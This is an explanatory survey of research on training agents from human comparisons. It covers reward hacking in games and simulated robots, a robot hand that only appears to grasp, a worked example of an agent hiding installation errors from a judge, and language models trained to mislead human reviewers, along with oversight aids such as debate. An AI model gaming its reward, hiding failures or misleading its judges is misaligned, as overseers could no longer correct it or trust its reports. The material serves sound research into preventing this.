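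The learned reward could also be badly wrong for extreme inputs. Leike and colleagues note that many neural networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so their estimate of the reward could go towards plus or minus infinity. OpenAI had warned in 2016 that a learned reward might contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. An agent that searches for reward has a strong incentive to find them. Leike and colleagues call the exploitation of such errors "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach, though they cite successful experiments as evidence that agents can sometimes avoid it.

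The method thus replaces a hand-written proxy with a learned one. The learned proxy is easier to correct, since a judge can lower the reward for bad behaviour without knowing what caused it. But it is harder to inspect, because it consists of neural network weights instead of a few lines of code.

An agent might also bypass the reward model. Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues regard the existing examples of this as somewhat contrived. Better comparisons might not help, and the remedy may have to be more secure software.

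### The boat race with a judge

Suppose a person had trained the CoastRunners agent by comparing two-second clips. One shows the boat in the lagoon, on fire and crashing into another boat, and the other shows a boat moving along the course. Anyone who knows the game is a race will choose the second clip. After enough choices like this, the reward model should give the lagoon a low reward, and the agent will no longer benefit from circling there.

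A different pair of two-second clips could lead to the opposite choice. The boat in the lagoon might hit a target while the racing boat only crosses open water. A judge who knows that targets score points, and who follows the 2017 instruction to consider only the events in the clip, might well choose the lagoon clip. It doesn't show that the boat has already hit the same target a hundred times.

Suppose such choices teach the reward model to give 1 point to a clip in which the boat hits a target and 0 to any other clip. If the racing boat hits a target in one clip out of five and the circling boat in three out of five, 100 clips of racing earn 20 points and 100 clips of circling earn 60. The learned reward then favours circling, just as the game's own score did. If the judge recognises the lagoon and their choices lower the reward for hitting a target there to −1, circling earns −60 and racing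 still earns 20.

Longer clips would make the circling easier for the judge to recognise. But in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model's input was only the last four frames. With that input, it could learn to give the lagoon a low reward, but it couldn't distinguish a boat's first visit from its hundredth. The agent might find another loop elsewhere on the course, and the judge would have to catch that one too.

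In 2016, OpenAI conjectured that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented" the circling, but did not report a test. OpenAI suggested that people could rate whole episodes or share control with the agent. The conjecture is more plausible for feedback on whole episodes than on two-second clips, because the circling would be obvious in a whole episode.

### Reservations at the time

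The most common objection in 2017 was that the method required too much human work. Engadget described it as encouraging but not widely applicable, because this kind of feedback was "much too time consuming". The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) noted that complex tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback, which could be expensive. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues largely agreed, writing that the number of clip pairs needed per task, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method could handle real-world problems.

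This objection also matters for safety, because the judge can catch new exploits only while the questions continue. An organisation that stops asking early to save money loses that protection, as happened with the Pong agent that kept the ball in play forever.

The proponents made modest claims for the work. Amodei told Wiblin that "by no means does this solve all safety problems". He also said that some colleagues at OpenAI saw it as ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to much more powerful systems, and accepted that they might be right. Leike called the work a small step in a direction few people had explored.

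The writer Wei Dai raised a deeper objection in 2018, after *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) presented DeepMind's agenda on the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai argued that human judgement is known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations, and that a very intelligent AI might quickly change a person's surroundings so much that their judgement fails. Leike agreed that this was important but placed it outside the agenda, which dealt with aligning one agent to one user. Wei Dai replied that it could not be left out, because many people would not call an agent aligned with a user if it followed the user's judgement into situations where that judgement no longer made sense. More comparisons from the same person would not solve this problem, because the person's choices would still be wrong even if the reward model predicted every one correctly.

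## What did experiments with games and simulated robots find?

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that researchers already used as benchmarks. Each task came with a written reward, which the researchers used to measure how well agents did but hid from the agents learning from comparisons. Some of these agents learned from people, mostly contractors, who compared clips. Others learned from a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher written reward. As a baseline, the researchers also trained agents on the written reward in the usual way.

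An agent that exploited a loophole in the written reward would have scored well, so these scores show whether an agent can learn a goal from comparisons, but not whether comparisons prevent surprising actions. Tests where people wanted behaviour that the written reward did not cover, or where researchers stopped the comparisons early, give better evidence about surprising actions.

### Simulated robots

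The robot tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, reaching for a target with an arm, and running on two or four legs. The judges' instructions were specific. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, judges were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved to the right, and to break near-ties by how high the centre was. Such instructions are close to a reward function put into words, so the judges did not have to work out what the task required.

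With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched those trained on the written reward in all eight tasks. Depending on the task, a person's comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as the simulated judge's. However, training on the learned reward was less stable, and the results varied more. If "unpredictable" means performance fluctuates from run to run, the learned reward made the agents slightly more unpredictable.

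With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated judge, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the written reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually came before a high reward. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, feedback from people produced better results than feedback from the simulated judge. The people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

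The human results come from one training run per task, while the other results are averages of five runs, so small differences between the results from human judges and the simulated judge could be due to chance. For two of the robots, one of the researchers did the judging.

### Atari games

For each Atari game, people made 5,500 comparisons. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model could not use it. On most games, training with people's comparisons worked about as well as training with the same number from the simulated judge, or slightly worse. The results were often similar to those from about 40% fewer simulated comparisons. The researchers suggest that this may be because people made mistakes, contractors disagreed with each other, or contractors worked at uneven times, so that too many comparisons covered the same stage of training.

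In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 comparisons were enough for agents trained with the simulated judge to match or nearly match the results of ordinary training. In Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but did not catch up.

In Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars, agents trained on human judgements did better than agents trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so it gets almost no points to learn from. The judges tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could start learning much earlier. The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since a different learning algorithm could reach similar results from the game's score.

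Human feedback worked worst in Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks. With human judges, the agent never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout. This is harsher than the original paper's results for Breakout, which were a score of about 20 with the simulated judge, and 50 with enough comparisons.

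### Goals that the benchmarks did not contain

The researchers also taught three behaviours for which no written reward existed, and did the judging themselves. One was a backflip by the Hopper robot. After about 900 comparisons and about 70 hours of practice in simulated time, the robot could flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

For comparison, OpenAI published the formula that had taken its researchers two hours to write:

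reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1m + 0.05s)

Here b is the speed of backward rotation, h is the robot's height, m measures how hard the motors are driving the joints, and s is the speed at which the robot moves backwards. The formula has no term for landing, which may be one reason it produced the less elegant backflip. A person comparing clips can mark down a clumsy landing even if they hadn't thought about landings beforehand. The evidence for this advantage is modest, since it consists of two videos judged by the people who designed the method.

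In the second test, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to run on one leg. The third used Enduro again, but the agent had to keep level with the other cars instead of passing them. After roughly 1,300 comparisons it stayed almost exactly level for much of the game, although changes in the background confused it. The game's score rewards passing cars, so the agent must have learned to stay level from the comparisons.

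*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reports that a simulated Walker trained on a written reward earned the maximum score while walking on only one of its two legs. A similar gait had been the goal in the Half-Cheetah test, but here it was a surprising action. When trained on 200 human comparisons instead, the Walker learned to walk naturally on both legs. Human feedback thus removed a surprising action that the written reward had allowed, and the fault was easy to see in a short clip. Lee and colleagues also repeated the backflip with only 50 comparisons, after first letting the robot explore a wide range of movements by itself.

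### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. All these tests used the simulated judge, with 700 comparisons per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game.

In tests on the simulated robots, clips were much more useful than single frames. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a short clip, and beyond a certain length, their judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips in that proportional range.

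The researchers also tried replacing comparisons with exact scores by training the reward model on the true total reward of each clip. For the robots, comparisons worked much better. The size of the rewards varied a lot, which made exact totals hard to predict. With comparisons, the model only had to get the order right. In the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better, since the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign.

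In the most important test for the safety argument, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning. This worked poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

The rallies happened because the reward model had learned only part of the goal. The simulated judge never made a mistake about the score, so bad judgement was not the cause. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few winning shots. Suppose the reward model learned from these clips to give −1 for losing a point, 0 for winning one, and 0.01 for returning the ball. These values would predict the judge's early choices fairly well, because most of those choices would be between a clip where the player missed the ball and one where it didn't.

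The reward model's flaws become a problem once the agent is good enough to return every ball. Winning a point earns no reward and interrupts the rally, so the best policy is to keep the ball in play forever. By this stage the agent spends its time in skilled rallies, and the reward model was never trained on comparisons of such rallies.

### What happens when the reward model stops learning

The next year, some of the same researchers tested this point more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They used nine games and added recordings of an expert player, which the agent learned to imitate before it began training on the reward model. Most runs used a simulated judge. After a successful run with 6,800 comparisons, they stopped updating the reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

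Agents trained with a finished, frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with one that was still learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agents found loopholes in the frozen model, and the reward it predicted climbed steeply while the real game score collapsed.

Many of the loopholes probably came from small errors in timing. The learned reward tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, so it could reward the agent slightly too early or too late. An agent can exploit this by repeating the rewarded moment and skipping the event the reward was meant for, as when the agent in Hero shot at a spider and turned away.

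Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. While the comparisons continued, the game score sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, but the drop was temporary. They conclude that feedback during training effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. It may be more accurate to say that feedback corrects reward hacking, since the agent had to use a loophole often enough for it to appear in the clips.

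In a few games, the human judges introduced loopholes. As in 2017, the contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. In Pong and Breakout they gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the score has no penalty for dying, they marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which led to what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

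These judges informally rewarded something that usually leads to success, as most of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study did in code. This had helped in Enduro, where any progress towards overtaking was useful, but it did harm when the agent could collect the reward repeatedly without succeeding. Replacing the written reward with comparisons therefore doesn't remove the mistake behind the CoastRunners loop, because a judge can make it too.

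Comparisons also give little information about how much better one event is than another. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 looks the same in the data as a choice between 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to include rewards in between. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for air, the agents never learned to surface, partly because their learned reward did not reflect how much more valuable it was to bring divers to the surface than to shoot enemies.

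McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same weakness outside Atari, in small grid worlds and continuous control tasks. Some learned rewards that had worked for the agent trained alongside them failed when used to train a new agent from scratch. How badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in its training data. Most experiments, including those of 2017, test only the agent trained alongside the reward model. That agent may do well just because the comparisons kept correcting it, even if the reward model has not learned the goal.

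### Judging behaviour before it happens

In all of these experiments, judges saw bad behaviour only after it had occurred. DeepMind's 2018 agenda had suggested asking people about hypothetical behaviour instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built a system that does this, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. They used a simulated judge, which labelled each step of behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing clips.

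ReQueST first trains a neural network to predict what will happen after each action, using recordings of earlier behaviour. This network serves as a learned simulator. A program then uses it to compose imagined behaviour of four kinds:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward
- behaviour unlike anything the judge has labelled

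The second kind is a search for reward hacking. If the reward model overrates some strange behaviour, the program is likely to find it and show it to the judge before any agent acts on it. The reward model then learns from the new labels, and the cycle repeats. When the agent acts, it uses the learned simulator to look ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

One test used a square map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, but in the upper right during testing, close to the trap it had to go around. In the main baseline, as in the 2017 method, the judge saw only what the agent actually did in training. This baseline never learned that the trap was unsafe, and its agent got caught in 75% of test runs. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never got caught.

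In the test, the system also corrected a mistake in advance. The first examples of good behaviour had moved up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model at first predicted a higher reward for going further, into the far corner. The program's search for high rewards led it to that corner, the judge labelled it neutral, and the reward model stopped making the error.

Reddy and colleagues designed this task to suit their method. The program could place an imagined agent anywhere on the map, including places that an agent would rarely have reached in training. When the real agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. It did help in a car-racing game even though training and test conditions were the same, mainly because the baselines' clips rarely showed a car leaving the road. But the learned simulator relied on recordings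 of agents acting at random, which might itself be dangerous in the real world.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena with no walls, without falling off the edge. Contractors first explored the arena while trying to stay safe, and the learned simulator trained on their recordings. Other contractors then watched videos generated by the simulator and again scored behaviour instead of comparing it, drawing a curve under each video to show how good every moment was.

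The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard agent, trained on a written reward in the real arena, collected all three but fell off at least 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. The ReQueST agent fell very rarely once in the real arena.

In another version, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena. That agent pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high level, and collected hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent did collect apples. Its reward came from the reward model rather than the blocks, so it presumably had nothing to gain by moving them. The contractors had also drawn low values whenever it came near the blocks. The experiment shows that people can discourage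 this kind of tampering if they know what it looks like.

The contractors' curves had a loophole as well. The contractors were told to draw higher values the closer the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues noticed this and added a written bonus for eating the apple. Preventing unexpected behaviour therefore still depended partly on a designer anticipating it.

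They also point out that judges need to recognise danger while it can still be avoided. A person can see an agent approaching a cliff edge, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe in an instant. Some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, are also so difficult that few people could make the safe recordings.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) returned to comparisons, again with real people, in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. A person first drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. A person then compares clips of these drives and can say whether safety was the reason for a choice.

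The program stores different numbers depending on the reason for a preference. An ordinary preference might count as 0.75 for the better clip and 0.25 for the other, while a preference based on safety counts as 1 and 0. With the Bradley-Terry formula, training on the ordinary preference pushes the clips' total rewards apart only until they differ by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25), while training on the safety preference keeps pushing them apart however large the gap is. Unsafe behaviour therefore tends to get a much lower reward than behaviour that is worse for other reasons.

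In tests on a racing game and a harder version with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that giving reasons for preferences could make the cars significantly safer, though it sometimes made performance or another kind of safety worse. Comparisons also led to better driving than other kinds of feedback. A plain comparison doesn't show how bad the worse clip was. Adding reasons partly solves this problem, but only for dangers that the designers have listed as possible reasons.

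### Repairing a written reward

The methods so far learn a reward from nothing, although a designer can often write one that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and use comparisons to learn a correction:

new reward = written reward + correction

They tested this on four tasks with faulty written rewards. Three came from the study by Pan and colleagues: the highway ramp, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. The fourth was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and one square has a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not. The written reward depends on how the tomatoes look, so an agent trained on it goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

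In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. The judge then compares complete runs by this agent with runs by a reference policy, an existing policy that may be mediocre but doesn't exploit the faulty reward. In the lockdown task, for example, the reference policy imitated strategies that governments had used. The program adjusts the correction to fit the judge's choices, and a new agent trains on the corrected reward.

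Many corrections would fit the same choices, so the fitting procedure favours certain kinds. If the written reward already ranks two runs in the right order, the procedure leaves their rewards unchanged where possible. If it ranks them wrongly, the procedure is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse run rather than raising that of the better one. This bias suits reward hacking, in which the written reward for something bad is usually too high.

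After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better agents than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, the agents did as well as those trained on a reward learned entirely from comparisons. Each round took from 361 comparisons (traffic and tomatoes) to 6,241 (lockdowns). The results are averages of three runs, and a simulated judge made all the comparisons.

The reference policy mattered a great deal. One baseline also learned a correction, but compared only the agent's own runs. In the tomato world, all of these runs headed for the sprinkler, and the judge preferred those that watered more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward for the few tomatoes along that route, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Comparing two bad runs can show which is better, but it gives the agent no example of the behaviour that the designer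 wants.

Learning the whole reward from comparisons also failed in the tomato world, in a way that closely resembles the CoastRunners failure. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had correctly learned that runs with more visits to tomatoes were better, but it rewarded every visit, although only the first visit to each tomato waters it. The agent collected its reward by staying at a single tomato. It learned this surprising behaviour even though the judge had answered from the true reward, with only some random errors.

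Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a simulated judge because collecting so many comparisons from experts would have cost too much. A person would have to compare two complete courses of a simulated pandemic, or long stretches of a patient's insulin treatment, and might not know which was better. The simulated judge could also tell whether the tomatoes had been watered. A person looking at the grid might have wrongly thought the sprinkler had watered them, just as OpenAI's evaluators in 2017 thought a robot hand was holding an object when it only appeared to be.

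## What can a human judge miss, and what helps?

In 2017, OpenAI used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. In a flat video image, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The judges presumably preferred these clips to ones in which the hand was off to one side. The reward model learned to predict that preference, so training rewarded the robot for appearing to hold the object.

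In Hero, a judge could see the agent's shots miss the spider, but the hovering hand looked as if it were grasping from the camera's angle. More comparisons from that angle would have reinforced the reward model's mistake of counting hovering as grasping. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

Some things, such as force, don't show in a video from any angle. The written rewards for the standard robot tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces the motors apply at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties before their experiments, because a person watching a clip can't see torque and so can't prefer the gentler robot. This made the tests fairer, but the good results on those tasks therefore cover only visible behaviour. A person watching a video of the itch-scratching robot might not notice that it was pressing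 hard enough to cause severe pain. A force reading on the screen would help in the same way as the white lines, if the designers knew that force was worth showing.

In all these cases, the judge lacks information or skill. Disagreement and bias are separate problems, which may remain even when judges see and understand everything.

### An agent that looks better than it is

Much of what a language-model agent does is hidden from the person judging it. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually doesn't see the web pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when an agent learns from a judge who sees only part of the situation.

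In this model, the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula but has to estimate the total reward of each run from what is visible. If several explanations fit what the judge sees, the judge averages over them, weighting each by how likely it seems. The standard learning algorithm assumes that the judge saw everything, so it treats these estimates as the true totals. It therefore trains the agent to make its work look as good as possible to the judge.

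Call the true total reward of a run *G* and the judge's estimate *G*ₒ. The judge can make two kinds of error:

overestimate: E⁺ = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*)

underestimate: E⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, by comparing the trained policy with the best possible one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy looks better to the judge, and the judge overestimates it by more on average.
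- **Overjustification:** the trained policy is truly worse, and the judge underestimates it by less on average. The agent has paid a cost to make a good impression.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in fifteen minutes. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan what to do next.

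Assuming unlimited comparisons and no random noise in what the judge sees, Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to the judge is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent average reward equals its true average reward, plus the judge's average overestimate, minus the judge's average underestimate. A worse policy can therefore look better than the best one only if its average overestimate is larger or its average underestimate is smaller.

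### A worked example

In one example, an agent installs software on a computer. It first installs a graphics driver, which earns it 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. The agent earns another 10 points if this installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. It can also run the installation with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation fails in that case, the agent loses 6 points, because the user also dislikes hidden errors.

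The judge reads only the log. If the driver appears in the log but CUDA doesn't, either the agent stopped or it failed and hid the error. Suppose the judge considers these equally likely. Stopping has a true total of 1 and a hidden failure has 1 − 6 = −5, so the judge values the log at their average, −2. An openly reported failure has a total of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look 2 points better than reporting it, although it is really 1 point worse.

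The table shows the averages for two situations. In one, the installation has a 50% chance of working, and the judge suspects a hidden failure behind half of all silent logs. In the other, the installation has a 10% chance of working, and the judge suspects a hidden failure behind 90% of them.

| Agent's plan | True value (50% chance, 50% suspicion) | Judge's estimate | True value (10% chance, 90% suspicion) | Judge's estimate |
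|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the best plan is to install CUDA and show any errors, but hiding them looks best to the judge, so the agent learns to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second situation, the agent should stop after installing the driver. However, a suspicious judge would take the missing log output for a hidden failure. The agent therefore shows overjustification: it attempts an installation that will probably fail, only to prove that it has nothing to hide.

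Telling judges to be more suspicious is therefore only a partial solution. It works in the first situation, where the agent learns to show its errors once the judge's suspicion exceeds 83%, but in the second, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm an exact description of what the judge believed. This corrected three of the four test cases where the standard method had learned the wrong behaviour, one of them by luck. In the remaining case, the first situation in the table, the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so even unlimited comparisons by the judge wouldn't show how much reward each version deserves.

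No people took part in these tests. The judge was a formula that averages perfectly, which Lang and colleagues consider an optimistic assumption. In practice, nobody has an exact description of what a judge believes. The results show that agents can learn to hide failures without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens.

### Waiting for the outcome

A judge could also wait to see how things turn out, as with an unusual move in Go. This helps only if the judge checks the part of the outcome that differs between good and bad behaviour. In the software example, a judge who later tries to use CUDA will find it missing whether the agent stopped or failed to install it and hid the error. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to look for damage left by the failed installation. A judge who did this reliably would give all three plans their true values, and the agent would no longer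 gain from hiding anything.

Lang and colleagues suggest two approaches that take less effort. Designers could mix a few judgements based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information, or let the judge question the agent about what it did. The second approach depends on getting truthful answers, which is an unsolved problem.

### Do language models learn to mislead people?

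The best-known experiment with human judges is from 2024 and used language models that were small even then, with about 7 billion parameters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such models get better at being right or only at seeming right. They chose two tasks for which they could check the correct answers:

- **Reading:** the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
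- **Programming:** the model wrote a short program to solve a problem. The judges, ten students with experience in the programming language Python, had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own.

The judges assessed answers to 250 questions per task, from models before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which, and earned more money for correct decisions. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two models, one using a reward model based on general chatbot preferences and the other using a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

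| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

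The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In one case, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than random guessing. They were as careful as before, since they used the full three minutes for reading both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, picked out misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which was harder to read. The judges therefore had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of it but failed the first test the judge tried.

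### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say they originally wanted to build on this work. When they reran one of the reading experiments, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced this to the training set-up. The program had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480. According to a check with the language model GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, persuasive arguments were the main thing left to reward.

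Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised the newer model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they returned to the shortened passages with the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They therefore think the original study greatly overstates the effect, though they do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

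Wen and colleagues had replied that they withheld the information intentionally, because real judges often can't check long documents either. That is reasonable to test, but they did not mention in their paper that the reward model couldn't see the passages, and they presented the set-up as standard practice. The study is therefore better evidence for Lang and colleagues' prediction, that a judge who can't check the facts will reward answers that look good, than for the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

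The replication covered only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming experiment has a milder version of the same flaw, since the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The experiment also used an automatic check instead of a learned reward. It mainly shows that an agent trained on a few easy tests can get faulty code accepted by people who use similar tests.

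### Does more time help?

The judges' error rates of over 40% before any reinforcement learning suggest that three minutes were not enough. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the study's list of correct answers, so people can judge these answers given enough time. But extra time is expensive, and it won't help a judge who lacks the skill or can't see the evidence.

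Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct, which for programs meant passing the full set of tests, about 34 per problem. These models became more accurate and misled the judges far less often when they were wrong. This supports rewarding actual outcomes where someone can check them. For programs, though, rewarding outcomes means going back to an automatic written reward, and the agent may find gaps in these tests too.

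Better displays can help a judge find more errors in the same amount of time. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual tool for checking large numbers of AI-written explanations. In a short timed task, people using the tool found more faulty explanations than people using a simpler one. Like the white lines around the robot hand, such a tool makes existing evidence easier to see but can't supply missing evidence.

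### Critiques written by AI models

Another AI model could read the material and point out flaws to the judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including reviews by AI models. In one case, an AI reviewer was the only reviewer to question why a paper described a device both as having no protective layer and as coated in a polymer. In another case, an AI reviewer found that a paper had reported numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value. An expert could easily confirm both flaws once they were pointed out, which makes such critiques useful to a judge. These two examples don't show how often AI critiques help or mislead.

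A wrong critique from an AI assistant can make a human judge's decisions worse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given a persuasive explanation may accept whatever the assistant concludes, which would defeat the purpose of having a human judge.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked factual claims with various kinds of help from an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning made more mistakes than people without help. Adding the assistant's stated confidence did not prevent this. People who saw only search results, or arguments for both sides, were not misled, but they also did no better than people without help when the assistant was right, perhaps because they ignored the material. A designer has to find a form of help that people use when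 it is right and reject when it is wrong, and none of the forms tested fully achieved both.

### Debate between AI models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. The idea is that a model can't easily hide an inconvenient fact if its opponent has a reason to mention it. In the CUDA example, an opponent with access to the agent's commands could show the judge which command hid the errors.

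Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many human judges make mistakes in consultancy because the model obscures the relevant evidence. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF in that the judge hears only from the model whose answer needs the judge's approval. But researchers usually make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, which is probably more often than a good model would.

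*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate, even if they had strong opinions beforehand. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better.

The most detailed recent results come from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the people in each experiment started with a mistaken belief about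 the subject, and initial accuracy ranged from 41% to 52%.

| What the judges received | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's judgement, while consultancy did not. Even after a debate, though, a single judge was wrong 42% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Such choices would be very noisy training data for a reward model. Voting helped more, but it requires several judges per question. Discussing the debate in groups afterwards hardly changed their accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

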